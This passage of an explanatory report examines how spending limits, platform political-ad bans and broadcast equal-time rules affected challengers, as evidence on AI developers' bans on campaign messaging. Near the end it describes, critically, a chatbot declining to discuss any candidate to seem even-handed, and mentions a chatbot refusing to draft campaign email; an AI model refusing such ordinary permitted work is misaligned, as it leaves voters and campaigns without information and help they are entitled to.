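Canada sets a limit for each federal district according to the number and density of its voters. Milligan and Rekkas (2008), in *Campaign spending limits, incumbent spending, and election outcomes*, found that the limits mostly restrained incumbents. Where limits were higher, races were less close, fewer candidates ran and fewer people voted. The study covers the elections of 1997 and 2000, according to the press summary *Campaign spending affects electoral outcomes* (2009). The Canadian study is weaker evidence than the Brazilian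 comparison, because crowded and sparsely populated districts may differ in ways unrelated to the limit. In Brazil, by contrast, Avis and colleagues found that the limit made no difference to turnout.

### What happened when American limits disappeared

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending as a restriction on free speech. The ruling concerned federal elections, but it also ended the limits that 26 states had placed on candidates for governor and the state legislature. Harvey compared those states with the others before and after the ruling.

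Republicans gained about 3 points of the vote in both kinds of race, relative to states that had never had limits. They also became 8 points more likely to contest a legislative seat. The effects on who ran were largest in the other party's territory. Republicans became 9 points more likely to run a candidate where Democrats had won at least once in the preceding years, while Democrats became 6 points less likely to run one where Republicans had won every time. Ending the limits thus brought out more Republican challengers and fewer Democratic ones, so it helped neither challengers nor incumbents as a group. Harvey suggests that donors are richer than the typical voter and tend to prefer candidates who favor less redistribution.

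Some of the Republican gain in 1976 may have been a recovery from 1974, the last election before the ruling. That election came just after the Watergate scandal and went very badly for Republicans, whose share of the legislative vote had fallen faster in the states with limits. When Harvey compared only districts with similar earlier results, the gain in legislative races shrank to about 1 point, though in races for governor it was about 5.

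Republican candidates for the US House gained in states that were also electing a legislature and a governor on the same day in 1976, but they did not benefit from the ruling in the five states with no state elections that year. This makes a general swing of opinion a less likely explanation.

### Limits on donors

The Supreme Court has treated contribution limits, which restrict what one donor may give, differently from spending limits and has often upheld them. A spending limit caps a campaign's total spending however many people support it, while a contribution limit sets no total but makes money harder to raise. A candidate who could have raised $50,000 from one backer may have to find fifty people who will give $1,000 each. An incumbent with a long list of past donors may manage that more easily than a newcomer, although the incumbent may also have more large gifts to lose.

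In *Campaign Spending, Diminishing Marginal Returns, and Campaign Finance Restrictions in Judicial Elections*, Bonneau and Cann (2011) conclude that strict contribution limits put challengers at a disadvantage. They base this on two findings from state high court elections between 1990 and 2004. First, each further dollar achieved less the more a candidate had already spent, but its value fell more slowly for challengers than for incumbents. Second, candidates spent less in states with stricter contribution limits.

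This supports Jacobson's view of how much a dollar of spending helps each side. The last step is less certain, because it depends on how much of the lost spending would have been the challenger's. States also choose their own contribution limits, and states with strict limits may differ in other ways that affect judicial elections.

Other research on contribution limits has produced different results. A 2006 study by Stratmann and Aparicio-Castillo, cited by Avis and colleagues, found that winning margins narrowed and more candidates ran when US states introduced limits. In studies that Harvey reviews, bans on corporate contributions are associated with more Democratic seats in state legislatures. The effect on challengers may depend on whether they or the incumbents relied more on the donors the law restricts.

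### Why the results differ

A spending limit has little effect if hardly anyone would have exceeded it. In French local elections, candidates in districts with more than 9,000 inhabitants face a spending ceiling, and those who win more than 5 percent of the vote can be reimbursed for expenses up to half that ceiling. Smaller districts have neither rule. Broberg, Pons and Tricaud (2022), in *Spending Limits, Public Funding, and Election Outcomes*, compared districts just above and just below the population threshold and found that the rules cut an incumbent's chance of reelection to a departmental council by 14.5 percentage points.

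Challengers gained because France repaid their campaign expenses, and the ceiling on incumbents' spending seems to have contributed little. In 1992 and 1994, France had the ceiling but did not yet repay expenses, and Broberg and colleagues found no effect in those elections. Few candidates were spending right up to the ceiling. After repayment began in 1995, challengers increased their spending disproportionately, and so did candidates on the left, who also became more likely to win.

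The electoral system matters too. The same French rules had no detectable effect in municipal elections, where candidates run on party lists and can share their costs. Candidates for mayor are also better known and already spend more, so extra money probably wins them fewer votes.

How well voters know the challenger may explain part of the contrast between Brazil and American court elections. Brazilian law gives candidates free time on television and radio, so a spending limit leaves them another way to become known, which a challenger for a state court may lack. Brazilian mayors were also not very secure, since fewer than half of those who ran again in 2016 won. Pastine and Pastine's theory predicts that a limit will help challengers in roughly this situation, where the incumbent has a small head start and the limit is not too tight. The Brazilian result does not refute Jacobson's worry,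 which was about popular incumbents and low limits.

### From a limit on money to a ban on a tool

The lower spending limit in Brazil helped challengers because it did not restrict most of their campaigns. OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging restricts small campaigns too, so the Brazilian result does not necessarily apply to it.

The Brazilian law was also much harder to escape than an AI developer's rule that a campaign can avoid by switching models. Candidates who overspent faced a fine of five to ten times the excess and could lose the right to run for office for eight years.

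Contribution limits are a closer parallel to a ban on AI than spending limits are, because they too make campaigning more expensive without setting a maximum. Bonneau and Cann's findings therefore deserve more weight here than in a debate about spending limits. If a ban made both candidates send fewer messages, and each lost message would have been worth more to the challenger, the challenger would lose more. But their study does not establish that strict contribution limits reduce both sides' spending equally, and a ban on AI may not reduce both sides' messages equally either.

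The French repayments may be the most useful comparison, though they gave candidates help rather than restricting it. Incumbents and challengers could claim them on the same terms, but challengers gained more because they had been shorter of money. A cheap writing tool could help challengers for the same reason, and a ban would take that help away. The effect would almost certainly be smaller, because the French state repaid up to half of the legal maximum, in money that candidates could have spent on anything from leaflets to hall rental, whereas a language model saves only some of the work.

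In Brazil, about half of the incumbents' losses were due to candidates who would not have run under a higher spending limit. This suggests that a ban on AI tools might do harm that goes unnoticed. If the ban discourages someone from running, that person will never send a request for a chatbot to refuse, and no survey of campaigns will include them.

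## Bans on political advertising by online platforms

Since 2019, several technology companies have stopped selling political advertisements, some for a few weeks and others permanently. These bans are the closest precedent for the AI developers' rules because in both cases a private company takes a cheap campaign tool away from every candidate. Unlike the Brazilian spending limit, which did not constrain most small campaigns, an advertising ban applies equally to candidates with $200 to spend and those with $2 million.

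### Who bought the advertisements

*Political Advertising Online and Offline* (Fowler, Franz and colleagues, 2020) examined Facebook and television advertising by candidates for Congress, statewide offices such as governor, and state legislatures in the 2018 US midterm elections. Of the 7,298 candidates who advertised on either medium, 6,024 used only Facebook, 1,032 used both, and 242 used only television.

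Few candidates for lower offices can afford television advertising. A station broadcasts to a whole region, so someone running in one small district pays mostly to reach people who can't vote there. Facebook sold advertising in small amounts and let candidates choose the area their ads reached. Fewer than 10 percent of candidates for state legislatures advertised on television in 2018, while close to 40 percent advertised on Facebook.

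For most offices, the gap between incumbents and challengers was also narrower on Facebook than on television. In the races lowest on the ballot, challengers were more likely than incumbents to advertise on Facebook. Incumbents put a larger share of their spending into television than challengers did, but that difference could be due to chance. Facebook seems to have helped challengers mainly by letting more of them advertise at all.

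Candidates as a whole still spent about ten times as much on television as on Facebook. A ban on Facebook advertising would therefore eliminate a small part of a typical Senate campaign's advertising, but all of the advertising of many state legislative candidates. In a race where neither candidate can afford television, both would lose Facebook advertising, but the incumbent would still be better known. Pastine and Pastine's model implies that the challenger would suffer more.

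Campaigns also use online advertising to find supporters. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Campaigns’ Facebook Ad Use Depends on Timing, Goals* describes a study of 24 US Senate candidates in 2018. About 35 percent of their Facebook advertisements were mainly for persuading voters, 31 percent for collecting contact details, for example through petitions, and 21 percent for raising money. An incumbent who built a mailing list in earlier elections can do without the petitions more easily than a first-time candidate.

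### Twitter, Facebook and Google stop selling

Twitter announced in October 2019 that it would ban nearly all political ads. Jack Dorsey, its chief executive, argued that politicians should earn their audience rather than buy it. LinkedIn, Pinterest and TikTok already had similar bans, and Spotify and Amazon soon followed. Facebook and Google, which until recently had received more than 77 percent of American spending on digital political ads, kept selling them through most of the 2020 campaign.

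*Breaking Blackout Black Boxes* (Brennen and Perault, 2021) describes the next steps Facebook and Google took. On September 3, 2020, Facebook announced that it would accept no new political advertisements in the week before the November 3 election, because there might be too little time to contest new claims. Campaigns could keep running any advertisement that Facebook had approved and shown at least once before October 27. Both companies then said they would stop all political advertising after voting ended. Facebook wanted to reduce confusion while officials were still counting votes, and Google classed the election as a "sensitive event".

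Google and Facebook at first made no exception to their bans for Georgia, where two runoffs on January 5, 2021, would decide control of the US Senate. Facebook extended its ban on November 11. Rob Leathern, who managed its advertising products, said the company had no "technical ability in the short term" to allow political advertisements in a single state. Google resumed selling political advertisements on December 10, and Facebook allowed them again in Georgia alone on December 16. By then, six of the nine weeks between the general election and the runoffs had passed.

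### How rich and poor campaigns coped

In a second brief, *The Only People Who Got Hurt Were the Small Guys*, Brennen and Perault (2021) tried to establish whom the bans had harmed. They interviewed 22 people, mostly consultants and campaign staff, along with three candidates for state office in North Carolina. They also searched federal spending reports and the platforms' archives of political advertisements, and compared Facebook spending in a random tenth of US House districts in 2018 and 2020.

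Campaigns had nearly eight weeks to prepare for Facebook's October cutoff. Candidates in the sampled districts spent about $30,000 more on Facebook in the week before the cutoff than they had in 2018, and about $160,000 less in the final week. Well-funded campaigns uploaded what one strategist called "back-up sets", extra advertisements for situations that might arise in the last days. The strategist's smaller clients prepared only one or two.

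A consultant at a large Democratic agency estimated that as many as 70 percent of its advertisements had trouble getting approved or restarted after the cutoff. Facebook blamed the problems on a glitch. Interviewees said that Facebook fixed such problems within 48 hours, but those were two of the last days before the election, and small campaigns had less money to make up the loss by advertising in other media.

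Campaigns in Georgia received large sums from across the country and used the money to look for substitutes for the banned ads. They bought time on the streaming services Hulu and Roku, spent an estimated $1.5 million on Snapchat, and worked with celebrities and minor influencers. MoveOn, a progressive campaign group, paid two local blogs $1,500 and $700. One consultant called the ban a "blessing in disguise" because it had pushed campaigns to try something new.

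A candidate for a state legislature could not easily do the same. The nearest equivalent to Facebook was probably programmatic advertising, in which software buys space across many websites and streaming services. Matching a list of voters to these services could take weeks, compared with hours on Facebook. A Republican consultant said smaller campaigns could access these services only through an agency.

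Brennen and Perault cite Wally White's campaign as an example of one with a lot to lose. White, a Democrat, ran for the North Carolina Senate against Phil Berger, the chamber's leader, who had held his seat since 2001. White spent $2,268 on about 65 Facebook advertisements and had 220 followers there, while Berger had nearly 130,000 and could reach them without paying. By the brief's figures, White raised $19,287 and Berger raised $2,094,345, a ratio of more than a hundred to one, although Brennen and Perault give it as ten to one.

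White heard about the cutoff only because a nonprofit, Tech for Campaigns, was helping with the advertisements. A volunteer who doesn't know OpenAI's rules is in much the same position. However, White could not reach Facebook's audience anywhere else at that price, but if ChatGPT refuses to draft a campaign's email, another model can do it.

Brennen and Perault selected White's campaign because it fitted their conclusions, so it illustrates their argument but does not test it. They did not measure votes, and they accept that the bans probably had little effect on election results. Their account of who found substitutes also depends heavily on interviews, because spending records are poor. In the last month of the 2020 election, campaigns sent 94 percent of their advertising money through consultancies, which did not have to report where they spent it.

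The pandemic makes comparisons with earlier elections even harder. Still, the finding that poorer campaigns lost more is credible because it fits what Fowler and colleagues found about who relied on Facebook, and because interviewees described in detail why small campaigns had trouble switching.

### Democrats and Republicans

Brennen and Perault also concluded that the bans probably hurt Democrats more than Republicans. In their sample of House districts, Democrats spent 43 percent more than Republicans on Facebook advertising in 2020. Democrats also depended more on small donors, whom campaigns often find through social media. People who gave less than $200 supplied about 33 percent of donations to Democratic candidates for federal office and about 17 percent of donations to Republicans. A Democratic strategist who worked on the Georgia runoffs said nothing had replaced Facebook for fundraising.

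Republicans had better substitutes for online advertising. One Republican strategist agreed that Democrats had lost more from the bans, because Republican campaigns could still reach their older voters by telephone, mail and television. Conservative posts also tended to spread further on Facebook without payment, and some Democrats had been buying advertisements to compensate.

The parties may also have differed in how closely they followed the rules. Several Democrats said they had avoided advertisements with precise voting information in case Facebook rejected them. One of them thought Republicans cared less about the rules, and a Republican described dealing with Facebook as "a cat and mouse game". This evidence is weak because it is mostly one party's opinion of the other, but in the contest model, a side that obeys a ban does lose votes to a side that doesn't.

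The evidence on which party the bans hurt is weaker than the evidence on money. Brennen and Perault interviewed thirteen Democrats and only six Republicans, because fewer Republicans agreed to talk. Both Democratic challengers in Georgia won, so any harm the ban did them did not decide the result. There is also no reason to expect a rule about AI to hurt the same party. That would depend on which party's campaigns rely more on the models, which the pattern of Facebook advertising in 2020 doesn't show.

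### An experiment in the presidential race

If political advertisements on social media have no effect, nobody loses votes when a platform bans them. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, tested whether they have an effect, with Meta's cooperation, during the 2020 election. They recruited 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and randomly divided them into groups. For six weeks before the election, Meta replaced all political advertisements in some participants' feeds with other advertisements. A control group kept seeing the usual advertisements, including an average of 23 political ones a week on Facebook.

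Removing political ads had no detectable effect on whether people voted, whom they voted for, what they thought of the candidates, what they knew about politics or what they donated. Allcott and colleagues had official records of turnout and contributions, so these results do not depend only on surveys.

An experiment that removes both parties' advertisements could miss effects that cancel out. If Biden's advertisements won as many votes as Trump's, removing both would leave the vote totals unchanged even if both sets worked. But Democrats saw mostly Democratic advertisements and Republicans saw mostly Republican ones, and the effects within each group were also indistinguishable from zero.

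The advertisements may still have had a small effect, which could be worthwhile because they were cheap. Allcott and colleagues can rule out a gain of more than 30 net votes for a party from an extra $1,000 of presidential advertising on Facebook. Earlier research estimated that television advertising gained about six votes per $1,000. Facebook advertising could therefore have been up to five times as cost-effective as television, or had no effect at all.

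At 30 net votes per $1,000, White's $2,268 would have gained 68 net votes. A ban on such advertising would deprive a poorly funded challenger of many more votes than that only if the advertisements worked far better for unknown candidates than they did for Trump and Biden.

Online advertising might matter more in state legislative races than it did in the 2020 presidential race. Almost every American voter had an opinion of Trump and Biden by the autumn of 2020, and the news covered both constantly, whereas an advertisement for a state legislative candidate may be the first time a voter hears the name. The presidential campaigns also put limited effort into changing minds on Facebook. About 46 percent of their advertisements there asked for donations and 26 percent aimed to persuade, and undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than people who had already made up their minds. Allcott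 and colleagues caution that advertising may have a larger effect earlier in a campaign or where voters' views are less fixed.

There is little direct evidence on less prominent races. Allcott and colleagues compare their estimates with those from earlier experiments, including one in a US state legislative race in 2012. Facebook advertisements in that race gained the candidate about 0.9 votes for every 1,000 times they appeared, compared with about 0.35 in the presidential race. But the standard error of the 2012 figure was nearly as large as the figure, so the true effect could easily have been zero. Enriquez and colleagues got a much higher estimate, 23 votes per 1,000, in Mexican municipal elections. That too could be due to chance, and their advertisements told people about the incumbent's performance instead of promoting a candidate.

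Allcott and colleagues also found no effect on the Republican share of the vote in state-level races. That does not rule out an effect on challengers, because advertising could have helped Democratic challengers in some districts and Republican challengers in others, leaving each party's total the same.

The experiment also let campaigns keep advertising to everyone outside the groups from which Meta had removed the advertisements, so no candidate lost a source of donations or had to find another way to build a mailing list. An experiment on individual voters cannot show how such losses would affect a campaign, or whether a ban would discourage someone from running.

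### Meta and Google leave the European market

The American blackouts were short, but Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements in the European Union in the autumn of 2025 and set no date for a return. A new EU regulation was about to require sellers to label political advertisements and disclose who had paid for them and how they were targeted. It would also prohibit profiling audiences with sensitive data, such as political opinions, and require people's explicit consent before a campaign could use their personal data to target them.

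Meta blamed its ban on political ads on "significant operational challenges and legal uncertainties," according to SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban*. The website Pulse-Z estimated that political campaigns had been spending around €87 million a year on ads with the two companies.

Large parties near the political center had spent the most on political ads. AlgoSoc's *What data reveals about Meta and Google’s political ad ban* (2025) compares party spending on Meta's platforms in ten EU countries since 2022. Center-left and center-right parties accounted for at least half of the spending in eight of those countries, and for 70 percent or more in Germany and Denmark. Based on those figures, one might expect a ban to help small parties catch up.

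The article nevertheless argues that small parties lose too. Parties for pensioners, animal rights and particular regions had used targeted advertising to find their scattered supporters. Denk, a small Dutch party that mostly represents minority communities, used to pay Facebook to show its messages to people interested in Arabic pop music or Turkish television dramas. Bloomberg's *Dutch Far Right Gets Unexpected Boost From AI, Political Ad Ban* (2025) reported Denk's complaint that the "online level playing field" Meta had created was gone.

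Local candidates have a similar problem. Who Targets Me, an organization that tracks online political advertising, points out in *Meta and Google’s Ad Ban Upends Political Campaigning in Europe* (2025) that a candidate who wanted to keep a library open could once reach the right neighborhood for a few hundred euros. But Facebook's software decides who sees an unpaid post, and may show it to people in another city.

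When online platforms ban political advertising, large parties can lose more advertising than small ones but be harmed less. They still have their television coverage, posters and members, whereas Denk, a small Dutch party, has lost one of its main ways of finding voters.

Without paid advertising, more depends on which posts people share. Provocative posts have an advantage because the platforms' software promotes whatever gets strong reactions. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, AlgoSoc's researchers tracked an anonymous Facebook page that used AI to make racist images and attacks on politicians. Journalists discovered that two far-right members of parliament ran it. For a time, the page got more engagement than any national politician did.

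### Two elections since the withdrawal

Hungary's April 2026 election was the clearest test so far, because the incumbent had done most of the advertising before the ban. *The Houdini Ads*, from EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, reports that the government and its allies paid for 87 percent of the roughly €10.6 million that political advertisers spent on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025. Lakmusz's *Fidesz spent crazy amounts of money on Facebook-ads* (2025) showed that about a fifth of the money spent on Meta in the last three months before the ban promoted the page of the prime minister, Viktor Orbán.

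Some observers still expected the ban to hurt the opposition. Who Targets Me predicted in October 2025 that Orbán's message would keep reaching people through Facebook's software, with help from paid influencers. Orbán then lost the election after 16 years in power. According to UTS (2026), journalists at Lakmusz, a Hungarian fact-checking site, concluded that the ban had done more good than harm because it severely disrupted the propaganda of Orbán's party, Fidesz.

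The challenger, Péter Magyar, did not need to buy an audience. In February and March, people shared each of his Facebook posts 2,325 times on average, compared with about 1,000 times for Orbán's, according to Telex's *Polish analysis finds that Orbán has lost the digital battle against Magyar* (2026). A challenger without such a following would have found it much harder to make up for the loss of advertisements. Magyar's party won with what Political Capital (2026), a Hungarian research institute, calls a historic result, so it is impossible to tell from the election whether the ban changed any votes, or how many.

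In this case the ban worked much like a spending limit, because the incumbent lost the most advertising and the challenger, who had bought hardly any, lost little. A rule against AI messaging could help a challenger in the same way if the incumbent were the main user of AI.

After online platforms banned political advertising, Fidesz turned to flooding social media with unpaid content and used AI-made disinformation on a scale not yet seen in any other EU country, according to EDMO's *Hungary's 2026 Election*. The ban may well have contributed to this, because campaigns that can no longer pay for an audience have more reason to produce large numbers of posts, and AI makes that easier. A restriction on AI might therefore matter more in Europe now than it did when parties could still buy advertisements.

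In Germany, the main losers may have been centrist parties. The far-right AfD accounted for only 2.75 percent of political advertising on the major platforms in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats each spent about five times as much as the AfD, and the Greens about ten times as much. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* argues that the ban probably helped shape the result of the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt by taking away a tool that the AfD's rivals used much more.

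That argument is plausible, but Who Targets Me doesn't estimate how many votes were affected. It says German parties had never been among Europe's largest buyers of online advertising, so the effect may have been small. The spending figures show that the same ban can take the most advertising from a right-wing party in one country and the least from a right-wing party in another. Predicting which side a rule will hurt requires knowing who used the tool in that election.

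### Candidates who advertised anyway

The European bans let many political advertisements through. In January 2026, 14 of the 106 Fidesz candidates running in constituencies placed 162 political advertisements on Facebook, and Meta caught only a fraction of them, according to Lakmusz's *Despite Meta’s ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026). University of Amsterdam researchers checked about 7,000 Dutch advertisements on Meta's platforms from early 2026 by hand and found that more than 500 came from parties or candidates in the local elections, according to Dutch News' *Meta’s own ban on political advertising “is not working”*.

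The most detailed evidence comes from the Cypriot parliamentary election of May 2026. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) describes how researchers searched the platforms' advertising archives for the names of all 753 candidates and their parties. They found at least 2,457 political advertisements that had passed Meta's checks. Meta removed fewer than 1 percent of them while they were running, and one candidate continued to advertise after 19 violations. On TikTok, which has banned political advertising worldwide since 2019, the researchers found 887 advertisements, with all 15 registered parties represented.

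Google had only one offender, with 15 advertisements. The researchers attribute this to Google verifying advertisers' identities. Meta asked buyers whether their advertisements were political but did not check whether the buyers were candidates.

Carolan does not report whether incumbents or challengers broke the rules more often, so it is unclear which group gained from the loose enforcement in Cyprus. Incumbents with professional staff may know how to get advertisements past the filters, but they may also have more to fear from a scandal.

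AI developers may find their rules even harder to enforce. Meta showed the banned advertisements on its own platforms, and after the Cypriot researchers met with the company, 687 takedown notices appeared within 30 hours. A campaign that drafts its emails with ChatGPT, however, sends them through another service, and outsiders have no public archive to search for them.

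## Broadcasting rules: equal time, free airtime and bans on paid spots

Governments have regulated candidates' use of radio and television for about a century, far longer than online platforms have restricted political ads. American stations must treat rival candidates alike, Britain and Norway ban paid political spots, and Brazil and Mexico provide free airtime. Small parties have had reason to complain about all of these rules, but broadcasters usually had to give candidates something in return for the restriction.

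### The right to equal time, and the right to carry nobody

The American rule began in the Radio Act of 1927 and is now section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934. A station that lets a legally qualified candidate use its airtime must give all other candidates for that office an equal opportunity. The current text, *Candidates for public office* in the U.S. Code, bars the station from censoring what the candidates say but does not require it to carry any of them.

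The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American stations, told broadcasters in a notice that "equal" means comparable time and placement (FCC, 2026). A station that gives one candidate ten free minutes in the evening can't offer a rival ten minutes at dawn. If the first candidate paid, though, the rival gets only the right to buy comparable time. In the last 60 days before a general election, stations can charge candidates no more than their lowest rate. This helps a little, but a candidate who can't afford even that rate gets no airtime from an opponent's purchase.

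Rivals have seven days to request equal time, according to Purdue University's *Equal-Time and the Kennedy-Nixon Debates*, and some have benefited from the rule. After Donald Trump appeared on *Saturday Night Live* during the race for the 2016 Republican nomination, NBC gave time to two of his rivals, George Pataki and Lindsey Graham.

But a station can also comply by giving airtime to no candidates. If it interviews one of seven candidates for ten minutes, the other six could claim an hour between them, so the easiest solution is to drop the interview. Congress knew of this possibility from the start. *Equality, Fairness and 315* (Blaine, 1964) quotes a senator who argued in 1926 that if all candidates could not speak on the radio, "no one should have the privilege". Many stations came to avoid political programs entirely, according to a textbook page, Macmillan's *Political Broadcasts and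 Equal Opportunity*.

NBC complained to Congress in 1959 that giving free time to the two main presidential candidates in 1956 would have meant giving it to about fifteen others, whose combined vote barely exceeded 1 percent. The network had a motive to exaggerate because it wanted to end this duty, but its arithmetic was right.

Candidates whom voters already know lose the least from being kept off the air. In 1956, when President Eisenhower was running for reelection, the FCC also ruled that a president's report to the nation did not count as a candidate's use of a station. An opponent could not give such a report. OpenAI's ban on bulk campaign messages may similarly not cover a legislator's official newsletter.

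### News exemptions and the debates of 1960

The equal-time rule became harder for stations to follow because of Lar Daly, a perennial candidate in Chicago who never won. In 1959 he ran for mayor against the incumbent, Richard Daley. Time magazine recounted that after CBS showed Mayor Daley greeting a Latin American diplomat at the airport, Lar Daly demanded equal time and got it. If a few seconds of news film could trigger the rule, no station could report on a mayor up for reelection without risking a demand for equal time.

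Congress amended the law that year to exempt candidates' appearances in genuine newscasts, news interviews and live coverage of news events, and in news documentaries where the candidate is incidental to the subject. This protected reporting, but it also gave editors back the choice of whom to cover, and a mayor's official duties, such as greeting a diplomat, make news more often than a perennial candidate's activities do.

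Under the FCC's reading at the time, none of the equal-time exemptions covered debates. Early in 1960, Congress considered a bill to require free network time for every party that had won more than 4 percent at the previous presidential election. Blaine attributes its failure mostly to the interests of the parties and the networks. The Democrats were short of money and wanted the time, the Republicans disliked the compulsion, and the networks lobbied against any legal duty while promising a series of free programs. In August, Congress instead suspended the equal-time rule for that year's presidential and vice-presidential candidates. Kennedy and Nixon then debated four times, before an average audience of more than 67 million.

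The networks increased their free time for the campaign from 29 hours 38 minutes in 1956 to 39 hours 22 minutes in 1960, which gives some support to their claim that the rule had held them back. The major-party candidates' time doubled to 37 hours 47 minutes. If minor candidates had the rest, their time fell from around ten hours to about an hour and a half. Blaine calls this a "virtual blackout" and concludes that only the minority parties seem to have suffered.

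The debates may have helped Kennedy more than Nixon, who was better known after almost eight years as vice president. Before the first debate, 39.3 percent of viewers polled wanted Nixon to win and 31.2 percent wanted Kennedy. After the fourth, Kennedy led by 40.5 to 38.1 percent. Other events in those weeks could also have shifted opinion, but Kennedy credited the debates with his victory. Lifting the restriction thus probably helped the lesser-known major-party candidate, at the expense of candidates who had even less exposure.

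Third-party candidates have been absent from almost every presidential debate since 1960, even though the suspension of the equal-time rule ended. In 1975 the FCC decided that debates could count as news events if an outside organization sponsored them, and it later dropped that condition. Broadcasters may now leave out third-party candidates, as Middle Tennessee State University notes in its account of the law.

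### Talk shows and James Talarico

The same choice between carrying everyone and carrying nobody arose again in 2026, over talk shows. The shows had relied on a 2006 ruling about California governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's appearance on *The Tonight Show with Jay Leno*. The campaign of his challenger, Phil Angelides, filed an equal-time complaint, but FCC staff decided that the interview was exempt as news, so stations did not have to give Angelides equal time. *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026) describes a long record of similarly broad readings of the exemption, including one that covered Howard Stern's radio show.

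On January 21, 2026, the FCC said it had no evidence that any talk show now on television would qualify for an exemption from the equal time rule, and that a program with partisan motives could not qualify.

In February the late-night host Stephen Colbert told viewers that CBS had blocked a broadcast interview with James Talarico, a Democratic state representative in Texas who was running for the US Senate. PBS reported that Colbert said the reason given was the equal-time rule. The Washington Examiner's *What is the FCC equal time rule* explained that, under the FCC's new reading, airing the interview would have entitled Talarico's primary opponents to comparable time.

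FCC chairman Brendan Carr denied that the government had censored anyone. He said Talarico had used the incident to attract attention and donations in a close race against Congresswoman Jasmine Crockett, according to Bloomberg Government's *FCC’s Carr Calls Colbert-Talarico Controversy a ‘Hoax’* (2026). Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, accused CBS of giving in to political pressure in her statement *Gomez Condems Censorship of Late-Night Interview* (2026).

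Colbert's show put the interview on YouTube, where the equal-time rule does not apply, and it drew 7.5 million views, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Talarico may well have ended up better off than if CBS had aired it, but his primary opponents missed out on the claim to time on CBS stations that a broadcast would have given them.

The FCC also opened an inquiry into ABC's daytime show *The View*, which had interviewed Talarico too. The inquiry's effect on bookings is the best recent evidence of who loses when a broadcaster turns cautious. Tani (2026), in *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry*, found that the show featured no candidate in a competitive midterm race between February and early July. Officeholders still came on, including Vice President JD Vance and Senator Chris Murphy, who were not on the ballot, and Senator Cory Booker, who was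 but had no primary challenger.

According to an unnamed source cited by Tani, a representative of New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, offered the show a joint appearance with two candidates for Congress, Darializa Avila Chevalier and Claire Valdez. The show was interested in the mayor but said it could not accommodate the other two, partly because of the inquiry. Both later won Democratic nominations. A source at the network said the program rarely books unelected local politicians, so the two might not have appeared even without the inquiry. But that practice could hardly explain why every competitive candidate disappeared from a show that had been a regular campaign stop since 1997.

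In a later notice, the FCC stressed that its rules do not prohibit any interview and only require comparable time for opponents. That is true, but it does not help an hour-long show covering a crowded primary. A legal scholar told NOTUS, in *Americans Tell the Trump Administration to Back Off ‘The View’*, that there is never enough time when there are too many candidates.

Fear of the regulator may explain as much of the caution as the cost of equal time does. In a separate matter, the FCC had ordered an early review of ABC's station licenses one day after Trump demanded that the network fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. In November a federal judge temporarily blocked that review and found ABC likely to succeed in its claim of retaliation (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). ABC also complained that the FCC was pursuing television shows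 it saw as hostile to the administration while leaving talk radio alone (Shepardson, 2026, *ABC says US TV regulator pushing Trump politics by targeting ‘The View’*).

AI developers have no equal-time duty, but they face a similar temptation to avoid discussing candidates altogether. A chatbot that discusses one candidate's record may seem biased unless it covers every opponent equally well, and it often has little information about the obscure ones. The safest way to treat them alike is to decline to discuss any of them. This is even-handed in the same way as a broadcaster giving no candidate airtime, and it leaves voters with whatever they already knew about the incumbent.

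### Two judgments on paid spots

Norway bans political advertising on television. Britain bans it on television and radio, for parties and for organizations with mainly political aims. Both countries have defended their bans as stopping rich parties and interest groups from buying an advantage, but a ban also stops a small party from buying the few spots it could have afforded on a local channel.

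Before the 2003 local elections, the Pensioners Party in Rogaland, a county in southwestern Norway, bought short advertisements on TV Vest, a local station. The station ran them despite Norway's ban on paid political spots. The media authority fined it 35,000 kroner, and the Supreme Court upheld the fine.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously in *TV Vest AS and Rogaland Pensjonistparti v. Norway* (2008) that the fine violated freedom of expression. Norway had argued that the ban protected weaker parties from richer ones, but the judges answered that the Pensioners Party was itself one of the weaker parties. Television news gave the large parties plenty of coverage and hardly mentioned the Pensioners Party, so paid spots were its only way to reach voters through television.

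Five years later the court decided the other way, by nine votes to eight, in *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom* (2013). An animal-protection group had made an advertisement showing a girl chained in an animal's cage, then a chimpanzee in the same position. The body that cleared British television commercials refused it because the group's aims were mainly political. The majority accepted the ban because Parliament and the British courts had examined it at length, and because they feared that if campaign groups could advertise, wealthy interests would set up such groups to get around the ban. The eight dissenting judges did not think that careful debate in Parliament could make the ban proportionate, and they saw no good way to reconcile the result with the court's earlier decisions.

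Access to an audience explains part of the difference. Animal Defenders had what the contest model calls substitutes, since it could still advertise in newspapers and online and take part in broadcast discussions, while the Pensioners Party had almost no other route onto television. But the pensioners could have used newspapers and leaflets too, so the judgments also depend on how much weight the judges gave to television itself and, in 2013, to the work of Parliament. Neither judgment establishes how many votes anyone loses because of a ban.

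British broadcasters must carry party election broadcasts for free, which gives parties a substitute for paid spots that campaign groups lack. Parties with more past and current support get more broadcasts, but a small party can qualify by contesting at least a sixth of the seats. Norway kept its ban on paid spots after losing a case at the European Court of Human Rights, and responded by strengthening the public broadcaster's duty to include small parties in its election coverage.

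### Free airtime goes mostly to the parties that won last time

Brazil and Mexico also forbid candidates to buy television spots and give them free time by formula. In the Brazilian governors' elections that economists have studied, the law divided a third of the time equally among the candidates and the rest in proportion to their parties' seats in the lower house of the national Congress. In a hypothetical race with six candidates, a newcomer whose party has no seats would get a sixth of the equal part, or 5.6 percent of the total. A candidate whose coalition holds half the seats would get 38.9 percent, seven times as much.

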